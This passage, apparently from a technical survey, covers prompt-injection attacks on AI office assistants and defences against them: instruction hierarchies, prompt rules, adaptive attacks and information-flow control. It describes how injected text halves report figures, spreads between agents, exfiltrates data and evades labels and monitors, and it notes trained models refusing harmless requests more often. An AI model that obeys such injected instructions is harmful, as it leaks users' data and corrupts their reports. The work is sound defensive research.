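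The researchers trained the model on two situations. When lower-ranked instructions agreed with higher-ranked ones, the model had to follow both. For example, the researchers split a request for a twenty-line Spanish poem into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as though the whole request had come from the top rank. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

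Training the model to follow the ranking raised robustness on all the main tests, by as much as 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the prompt worked far less well. However, the trained model refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to detect such refusals. The researchers also simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore, which would not suit an office assistant that has to follow a template's notes.

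OpenAI's ranking now has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it as a rule. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that the instructions at level i allow. Working down from the top,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a user asks for a report in English. The model should follow a template's instruction to write dates with the day first, because the report can satisfy both requests. But it should ignore an instruction in a source to write the report in French, because that conflicts with the user's request.

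This rule does not block self-copying instructions. A model can write the quarterly report a user requested and also obey an instruction in a source to copy a paragraph into it. The two instructions don't conflict, so under the rule, taken literally, the model should obey both. To prevent this, a platform would have to add a higher-ranked instruction to include only the source material the user requested. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by also having the model ignore unrelated instructions, but then the model has to judge which instructions are unrelated.

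Four levels are also rather few for an office, where the company's own template and a downloaded market analysis may both arrive as tool results and so get the same level. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for training models on five levels and reports that earlier published methods had at most four.

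Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini with an attacker model that wrote low-ranked messages conflicting with higher-ranked instructions, tested them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revised them. They then offered 127 paid workers bounties for getting the model to break simple rules, such as one against revealing a PIN. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, despite making more attempts per task on the trained model (52 against 33). Training slightly reduced the model's quality in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

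The workers' success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. This rate is closer to the risk a company faces when someone sends it an untested injection. The per-task figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can practise privately and then send only the version that worked.

### Safety rules that users write themselves

People who cannot retrain a model can still tell it which sources to distrust. Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentWorm, collected three sets of such rules from public templates for OpenClaw agents. The mildest set calls for general caution with links and outside actions. The next adds that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data, not instructions. The strictest also forbids the agent to change its own configuration files in response to requests in outside content.

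The attack was run on four models through three routes: a web page, an add-on package for the agent, and a direct message. Each cell had 20 trials.

| Rules in the prompt | Web page | Add-on | Message | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside content is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Configuration files protected | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

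The rule about data is the closest to a trust label, and it added almost nothing to the effect of general caution. With so few trials, the higher rate for add-ons under that rule could be chance. Only the rule that named the files under attack made a large difference, and someone has to foresee the attack to write such a rule. Fewer than 5 of the 393 public templates the researchers examined had one.

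If each agent has five contacts, as the researchers assume, the strictest rules would lower the reproduction number from about 3.3 to 1.9, so the attack would keep spreading. With two contacts, it would fall from 1.3 to 0.7, and the attack would die out. The same rules could therefore contain an outbreak in a small team but not in a busy shared channel.

### How robust the newest models are

Training against injection has improved a lot since 2024. To build GPT-Red, OpenAI trained an attacking model and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and completing their original task. The finished attacker could break nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5.

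In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained on these attacks, failed OpenAI's hardest direct injection test one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time against Sol. Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection through developer tools and web browsing. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

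A score above 97% can still leave enough failures for an attacker to find and reuse, and Måløy's Word attack also worked on GPT-5.6. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could see the whole conversation, which helps an attacker. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44–81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a platform can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

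*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested a task closer to office drafting, in which models wrote compliance documents from source files that contained injections. On average, the attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% with GPT-4o and more than 83% with three small open models. Sonnet 5 resisted every outright attempt to override its task, so the attacks that succeeded against it were other kinds of injection.

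### Labels as advice

The main objection to all these methods is that they rely on the model to follow the labels, and that same model is what the attacker is trying to mislead. Microsoft acknowledges this limit by classing spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. Engineers moved the signals to other frequencies so speech would not trigger them by accident, but people who learned to produce the right tones could still make free calls. Later networks sent control signals through a separate channel. Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to build such a channel into current language models.

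*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides some evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. Researchers placed identical web text inside different role tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which role it assigned to the text. Tags and writing style affected the same internal features, and style had the stronger effect when the two disagreed. When text imitated another role, the model assigned it that role and gave it the same influence. An attacker may therefore not need to forge a label if the injection sounds enough like the user.

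Training a model to respect labels also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that such a model gives more influence to any text with a privileged tag, even if the software assigned the tag by mistake. In the Word case, the second carrier was a report from a colleague. If a platform labelled that report as trusted because of its author, the label would give the injected instructions more influence.

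Finally, a warning not to obey a text may not help much when the text contains no instruction. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a study from Amazon, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested false claims that bear on the agent's task. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to base the refund on the order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false refund policy to justify $1,074.99. The agent can't simply disregard the evidence, because it has to read it to settle the dispute.

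The Amazon researchers built 90 such cases. They warn that a model may accept a claim like the buyer's as evidence even when the platform has marked the text as external. Filtering has a similar weakness. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks that stated the attacker's goal directly to 2.4%, but false claims about the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. The researchers argue that trust should depend on the decision. The buyer's evidence can establish what the buyer says happened but not how much the platform pays, and a single "untrusted" mark does not capture that difference. These false claims do not copy themselves, so this weakness affects the accuracy of a report more than the spread of an injection.

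### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. One method estimates mathematically which wording changes would make an attack more effective. Another trains a model to write attacks, and a third alters existing attacks and keeps the most successful. All three repeatedly propose wording, score the results and use the best attempts to propose more. The researchers allowed a lot of computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also ran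 an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows some of those meant for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the source | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
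| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. But human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Together, they broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated mutation method broke 69%.

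Some successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Reminding the model of the user's request does not help here, because the attack appears to serve that request. Attacks on the trained models often imitated instructions from the system, which fits the later finding that a text's style can influence the model more than its tags do.

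The study is less conclusive about spotlighting than the table suggests. Nasr and colleagues describe the version they tested as delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Random datamarking might have resisted the attacks for longer, although Lee and Tiwari's counterattack shows that a fixed marker is not safe either. The attackers could also see the result of each attempt, which is realistic for an office assistant because anyone can buy a subscription and practise on their own documents.

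*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) later tested such defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract protected information over as many as 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. A separate output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This difference is a good argument for having software outside the model enforce trust labels, although stopping a leak of protected information is probably easier than recognising a reworded instruction in a report.

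### What labels do against ordinary attacks

Defenders of labels reply that delimiters or a safety rule add only a few words to each request and need no second model. They also argue that many attackers will not run hundreds of trials. Nasr and colleagues similarly concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Defensive instructions in the prompt can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computer tasks with 56 kinds of attack, which succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. On a subset where attacks succeeded especially often, defensive instructions lowered the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate safety classifiers left it at about 44%. The instructions also made some models less useful, to varying degrees.

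If transmissions between assistants fell by the same proportion, about 75%, a reproduction number of 2.1 would drop to about 0.5, and the injection would die out. The 43% reduction from AgentWorm's strictest rules would lower it only to 1.2. Prompt instructions alone might therefore stop an untailored injection in one setting but only slow it in another.

The benefit may also shrink as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranked instructions made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the model to respect the ranking, such additions made it only a little more robust and reduced its ability by more than before, and some reduced both robustness and ability. A second model that checked the answers still cut human attackers' success from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks.

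A platform that uses labels should retest them whenever it changes the model, on real drafting tasks as well as on attacks. Random datamarking seems a better choice than delimiters, provided it doesn't spoil quotations and tables. When the platform estimates how much its defences reduce the spread of injected instructions, it should count the labels' contribution only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them.

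## Enforcing trust labels outside the model

A model can fail to follow a trust label in its prompt. A platform can instead keep the labels in ordinary software that checks them before the assistant acts. An injected instruction may still cause the model to try to email a file to an attacker, but the software blocks the email because the model has read untrusted content. This method, called information-flow control, doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because the software checks only where information came from and what the assistant would do with it.

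### Denning's lattice and Biba's rule

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the general theory in 1976. In her model, every piece of information has a label, and a policy defines which labels information may flow between. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. Software can therefore compute a single label for a result drawn from any number of sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, describes current defences for agents as an extension of this work.

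Early systems used labels mainly for secrecy, so a program that had read a secret file could not write to a public one. Later in the 1970s, Kenneth Biba applied the idea to integrity, or how far information can be trusted. His strict rule reverses the secrecy rule, so a trusted program may not read untrusted data and an untrusted program may not write to trusted files. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but drops its trust level to the lowest level it has read. Assistants need something like the looser version, because an assistant that couldn't read outside documents would be little use for drafting.

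For an assistant, the rule has two parts. Let t(xᵢ) be the trust level of item xᵢ in the context window, with higher numbers for more trusted items. Whatever the model produces then has the level

t(output) = min(t(x₁), t(x₂), …, t(xₙ)).

Let r(a) be the level that action a requires. The software carries out the action only if

t(output) ≥ r(a).

Suppose a user's request has trust level 3, an internal report has level 2 and a downloaded market analysis has level 1. The company requires level 1 for adding text to the draft, level 2 for overwriting another file and level 3 for sending email outside the company.

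| In the context window | Level of the output | Add to draft | Overwrite a file | Send outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request and internal report | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Request, internal report and market analysis | 1 | Yes | No | No |

The software uses the lowest trust label because it cannot determine which source influenced which word. Once the model has read the market analysis, any sentence it writes may have been influenced by that analysis, so the rule treats every later sentence as if it was.

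A secrecy label often lists the people who may read a text, and a text based on two sources is open only to people on both lists. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to know the sales figures yet. Priya's email is open to Alex and Priya, and Marco's to Alex and Marco, so a reply written after reading both is open only to Alex. The software will not send it to Marco without asking. The check prevents an accidental leak here, and it would also stop an attacker who tried to get the figures out.

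### How one source marks everything untrusted

The minimum trust label can fall during a session but never rise, so once the assistant opens an untrusted file, everything it writes for the rest of the session is labeled untrusted, even passages unrelated to the file. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this problem label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it label explosion.

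It happens quickly when an assistant chooses its own sources. If a share u of the files is untrusted and the assistant draws n files independently, the chance that its draft is untrusted is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

If 5% of files are untrusted and the assistant reads 20 chosen at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one is untrusted and the draft is labeled untrusted too. If drafts keep their labels when users save them, the share of untrusted files rises, and later drafts are even more likely to be labeled untrusted. Soon the platform must either block a lot of harmless work or ask for permission so often that people approve everything.

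### FIDES

Microsoft researchers designed FIDES to limit label creep. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose planning model chooses one action at a time and normally receives no untrusted text. It works in six steps.

1. A tool, such as one that reads email, returns a result with a label on each field. The sender's address might be trusted and the body untrusted.
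2. FIDES compares each label with the current label of the context. If a field would lower the context's trust level, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model chooses the next action. It can hand a variable to a tool without reading what is in it.
4. If the task requires reading the hidden text, for instance to summarise it, FIDES gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that inherits the labels of everything behind it.
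5. If the planning model can't continue without seeing a value, it can open the variable. The context then takes on that variable's label.
6. Before every tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. If it blocks the call, the planning model receives a notice and can try something else.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model calls the email tool and gets back a variable name. It has the quarantined model summarise that variable, gets a second variable name, and sends the second variable to the colleague. Because the planning model has read no untrusted text, its decision to send and its choice of recipient are trusted, even though the summary is not. FIDES labels these parts of an action separately, so a policy can require a trusted decision and recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

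FIDES tracks only direct flows of information, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls might still infer a little about the data it has seen. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter standard but rejected it because it would rule out too much ordinary work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how often FIDES gives up after a policy blocks its plan.

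### CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the pairing of a planning model with a quarantined one. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this design and fixes a weakness in it. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never saw the injection.

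Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL deals with this.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. Where the program needs something from an untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model and states the format of the answer, such as an email address.
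4. The interpreter records which earlier values each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If Bob's address came from an untrusted text and isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter asks the user before sending.

CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in fixing the whole plan before anything reads untrusted data. The data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. FIDES plans as it goes, so it can adapt the plan to new data, but it lowers its trust level whenever the planning model reads untrusted data.

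Both systems work poorly when the steps are in the untrusted text, as when a user says "do the tasks on my list", because they are built to prevent the assistant from following instructions found in a document. An office template is a mild case of this problem, since the assistant can safely follow the notes in it only if someone has labelled it as trusted.

Fixing a plan in advance also gets harder as the work gets less predictable. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On a standard test with well-defined tools, the average plan had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. For computer use, it had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because the program had to allow for every pop-up and failed click. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

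### Letting some information through

Variables limit label creep only while the planning model doesn't need to read the text stored in them. When it needs information from that text, the platform has to provide it without also passing on instructions. The cleanest way is to accept only answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits, while a free sentence has no such limit. FIDES can include the format in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but not an untrusted sentence.

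In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar. A hostile email could cause a false entry, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox. For the same reason, a growth rate that reaches a report as a bare number cannot carry a copying instruction.

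The platform can also ask a person to check the text and endorse it, which raises its trust label. This is flexible, but Willison worries that people who see constant requests will approve them by reflex. Endorsement also covers only what the person could see, so if a user endorses a file that contains hidden white text, the platform should raise the label of only the visible text.

Other researchers try to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method in which software looks for the sources that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone. The new answer gets the label of those sources, which is largely accurate because the model did not see the others the second time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much of each source an output contains. These would reduce false alarms, but a policy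 that relies on an estimate can no longer offer a guarantee.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) extends tracking to paraphrases, to a text's influence on an agent's decisions, and to memories that last between sessions. In 400 test scenarios, its system, NeuroTaint, was much better than FIDES at detecting whether information from a given source had reached a sensitive action. NeuroTaint analyses records after the event, so it would suit an investigator tracing an outbreak better than a platform trying to block one.

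### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a common test for these systems, with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace messaging (Slack) settings. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1 model. The simple version keeps one label for the whole context and hides nothing.

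| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
| Simple labels | 48 | 75 | 38 | 17 | 44 |
| FIDES | 65 | 68 | 56 | 54 | 61 |

Simple labels reduce the number of tasks the agent completes by nearly half, a drop of 40 percentage points, because of label creep. FIDES recovers 16 of those points, which is the gain the researchers emphasise. However, a company deciding whether to install FIDES would compare it with an unprotected assistant, and FIDES's completion rate is 23 points lower. Some of this loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

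Drafting tasks should fare better than the average. In 95% of the office tasks, the right sequence of actions doesn't depend on the content of the untrusted text, compared with a little over half of the banking and Slack tasks. The actions needed to write a report from four named files usually don't depend on it either.

FIDES also stopped every attack that the researchers counted as a real injection. In tests with the older GPT-4o, the unprotected agent carried out 152 injected tasks, compared with 21 for FIDES with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. But the researchers had labelled every field that any AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, and when the labels are perfect, the rule guarantees that these attacks are blocked. The test is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of enforcement than of how well it would work in an office where some labels are wrong.

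Several other teams have tested CaMeL. In *DRIFT* (2025), which used GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against CaMeL. But CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 48.3% to 35.4% and used about seven times as many tokens. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL took an average of 105 to 165 seconds per task, depending on the model, which was 10 to 100 times as long as an unprotected agent took.

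A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL resisted the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping, often just returning the text it had found. The researchers attribute this partly to their model, MiniMax-M2.7, which did not always produce a program that CaMeL could run, so stronger models should do better.

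Newer systems are designed to reduce this overhead. *ToolFence* (2026) gives each task a list of permitted actions and parameters and checks every call against it, using a faster process for kinds of call it has already reviewed. It reports almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo and far less delay than CaMeL. *PACE* (2026) lists other recent designs, including one that tracks the origin of each argument in an action and one that requires new permission if a planned action changes.

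Adaptive attackers succeed less often against this family of defences than against filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrites its injections after learning only whether each one worked. On a GPT-4o mini agent protected by PIGuard, a text classifier, fixed attacks had a 0% success rate and adaptive attacks 28%. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts tool calls, held up against adaptive ones. Attacks worked much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said, which leaves the software with little to enforce.

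*INFUSE* tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent on agents that work through a computer's command line. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with available figures. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of the two controls. The command line may be part of the problem, because a single tool there can do almost anything, and permission to use it therefore rules out very little.

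### Labels lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. One queried a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator instructed the other two. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack, but the database contained an injected instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

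The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. The coordinator then pasted the summary, including the injection, into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as a request from its user, so its planning model processed the injection as trusted text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

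The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions, and the data arrives as variables that keep their labels. On an extended version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two suggests that ordinary attacks rarely exploit the boundary between agents, but the Slack example shows that an attack designed for it can. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. Files saved without their labels create the same vulnerability as messages passed without them.

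### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES, an optional, experimental information-flow control feature in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In the post's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, and one report tricks it into reading a file of secrets and posting the contents in a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then marks the session as private, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

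By default, the toolkit hides untrusted text in variables. But if a developer forgets to label a tool's results, FIDES treats them as trusted and public without any warning, which creates a security gap. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That seems the better default for a platform where injected instructions are a concern, even though it would increase label creep.

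Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant. GitHub's server for AI agents can now label material from public code repositories as untrusted and from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple and probably right most of the time, but an office suite that copied it would make a serious mistake. It would trust files like Måløy's second carrier, a private file written by a colleague's assistant. Microsoft has not announced the method for Copilot in Word in either post.

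OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a narrower control in ChatGPT called Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the assistant find another way. Safe Url protects secrets, but it isn't designed to keep a report accurate.

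### Why halved figures get through

Suppose an assistant with FIDES or CaMeL drafts the quarterly report from the internal accounts and the downloaded market analysis, and every label is correct. The planning model never reads the analysis. It has a quarantined model write the report from both sources and puts the result in the document, as the user asked. The quarantined model reads the injected instructions in the analysis, halves the figures and copies the instructions into the draft. Every tool call matches the plan, so the software blocks none of them.

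Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't protect against attacks like the one in AgentDojo that only makes the assistant recommend a particular place to visit, because such attacks don't affect the plan or the confidentiality of the data. Their total of zero successful attacks excludes these cases, which they did not count as real injections. They point out that the altered text still has an untrusted label, which the application could display to the user.

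CaMeL has the same limit. Foerster and colleagues, whose team includes two of CaMeL's developers, explain that fixing the plan does not stop hostile content from shaping what the quarantined model returns. A policy can catch some of this, such as a changed recipient, but only where the tool's purpose is clear enough to write a rule for. Their example is a mouse click, which might log a user in or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer. A tool that edits a Word document is similar, since replacing a number may be a correction or a fraud.

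Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so a summary can repeat a hidden instruction to its reader. They recommend checking outputs separately.

A stricter policy could require the draft's text to be trusted as well, but the report could then use nothing from the market analysis. Costa and colleagues expect such a rule to reduce usefulness considerably.

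Information-flow control can therefore stop an injection from sending files out, overwriting other documents or planting memories, provided that the platform requires trust for each of these actions. In the file-sharing simulation, it would have cut off the attacker's server. But the injection can still spread, because an assistant can write a carrier as part of a permitted draft. AgentWorm's agents similarly kept passing the text on when they could not run unapproved commands.

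A platform could narrow the gap by keeping its sources apart. A quarantined model would read the market analysis without access to the figures from the accounts, which the platform would store in variables. The drafting model would write the variables' names in place of the figures, and software would fill in the numbers when it saved the document. An injection in the analysis could then not halve the company's figures, although it could still distort the paragraphs about the market.

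This arrangement is awkward for sentences that depend on both sources, such as one comparing the company's growth with the market's. The platform could take the market's growth rate from the analysis as a bare number, which can't carry an instruction into the report, but the attacker could still have supplied a false number.

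## Keeping trust labels when files are saved, shared and found again

FIDES and CaMeL record where text came from while an assistant works on a task, but the labels are usually lost when the session ends. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that FIDES does not keep its labels when an agent saves a summary to memory. Saving a draft as an ordinary file also loses the labels.

Suppose the platform in Måløy's Word example correctly labels both the market analysis and the report drafted from it as untrusted. A month later, a colleague's assistant finds the report on the company's drive. If the label is gone, the report looks like a trusted employee's own work.

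### Where a label disappears

A label can disappear at any step that makes a new copy of the text.

1. Text extraction. The application converts a file to plain text for the model. A label in the file's properties stays behind unless the application passes it on separately.
2. Summarising. The model writes new sentences, and nothing in their wording shows which source they came from.
3. Copy and paste. The clipboard transfers the words and perhaps the formatting, and the new document's history names the person who pasted them.
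4. Format conversion. A program that exports a Word report to PDF copies only the properties it recognises.
5. Upload. The storage service records who uploaded the file, which may be someone who got it from outside.
6. Search. The assistant's search tool returns passages from an index. If the index doesn't store a label with each passage, the assistant receives the text without one.
7. Memory. The assistant saves a note in its own words and later loads it as something it knows about the user.

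Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models lose track of sources when they summarise what they have read. In their example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitors. The agent's memory then describes this as the user's own workflow, so a later action appears to have the user's support. In tests based on AgentDojo, 96–100% of the saved memories presented outside content as the user's history or as something with similar authority. The models were small and were not prompted to keep track of sources, so current assistants may do better. But the summaries often contained no suspicious wording, so a text filter would have little to detect.

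### The precedent in Windows

Windows already has a label for files from the internet, called Mark of the Web. Browsers and email programs add it when they save a download (Stevens, 2022, *7-Zip & MoW*). The mark is a small piece of data named Zone.Identifier, which the NTFS file system stores alongside the file's contents. It includes a number for the file's origin: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites.

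Word opens a marked file in a restricted mode. According to Microsoft's *Protected View*, users can read the file there but have to enable editing before they change it. In 2022 Microsoft also began to block macros, the small programs inside Office documents, in marked files. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives the order of the checks:

1. If the file is in a folder designated as a Trusted Location, the macros run.
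2. If the macros have a digital signature from a publisher that the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the company has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's macros before the 2022 change, they run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them. The user can still tick an Unblock box in the file's properties, which removes the mark.

Blocking macros doesn't stop Måløy's attack, which uses only text, but an assistant needs much the same mechanism. The program that fetches a file records its origin, and another program later uses that record to restrict what the file can do, without analyzing its contents.

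The mark is easy to lose. Only NTFS drives keep it, so a file copied to a FAT32 memory stick arrives without it. Files that OneDrive's sync program downloads also lack the mark, as do files that a user opens from the OneDrive website with Open in Desktop App. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot found a carrier in OneDrive unprompted. An assistant that relied on this mark would therefore miss many of the files it finds by searching.

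Some archive programs also dropped the mark when extracting files. No Longer Set's *Details about the Mark-of-the-Web (MOTW)* found in a test that the unzip tool built into Windows passed the mark from an archive to the extracted file, but the popular program 7-Zip did not. On 7-Zip's forum, its developer, Igor Pavlov, objected to the overhead of adding an extra stream to every file (Pavlov, donnie B. and Lawrence, 2016). Version 22.0 added the feature in 2022 as an option, off by default.

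Later versions of 7-Zip and ALZip also preserve the mark when a user extracts files from an archive inside another archive. *Trust Propagation Failure in the Recursive-Execution Path of Nested Archives* (2026) tested both programs on Windows 11, comparing extraction to a folder with opening a file directly in the archive viewer. As the title indicates, the mark still failed to carry over when a user opened the file directly, ten years after the forum discussion.

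### Whole files or separate passages

The simplest choice for an assistant is to give each file one label, set to the trust level of its least trusted source. But this causes label creep, because a single paragraph from an untrusted source makes the whole file untrusted.

An office suite could instead label passages. A paragraph that the employee typed would keep the employee's trust level, while a paragraph that the assistant wrote would get the level of whatever the assistant had read. An assistant that later reads the file could then treat the two paragraphs differently. Editing three words of an assistant's paragraph shouldn't raise its level, because the employee may not have checked the rest.

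Xu and colleagues label the individual claims that an action depends on, such as an account number or a recipient. Each claim gets the trust level of the least trusted source that supports it. If a summary combines a user's preference with an address from a web page, the address keeps the web page's trust level.

Ouyang and Hou record how each new memory entry derives from earlier ones. When an agent saves entry c, their system lists every earlier entry p that was in the context window and gives the link a weight w(p, c) from 0 to 1, for how strongly p influenced c. The new entry inherits the worst label among its strongly linked sources:

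risk(c) = max risk(p), over all p with w(p, c) > τ.

Risk runs from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text, and the platform sets the threshold τ. An untrusted label persists through any number of summaries as long as every link in the chain exceeds τ.

Setting the threshold τ is difficult because influence may fade with each summary. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, as in one of the scripted tests. The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the first four summaries would keep the label, but the fifth would lose it and count as trusted, even if it still contained injected instructions that worked.

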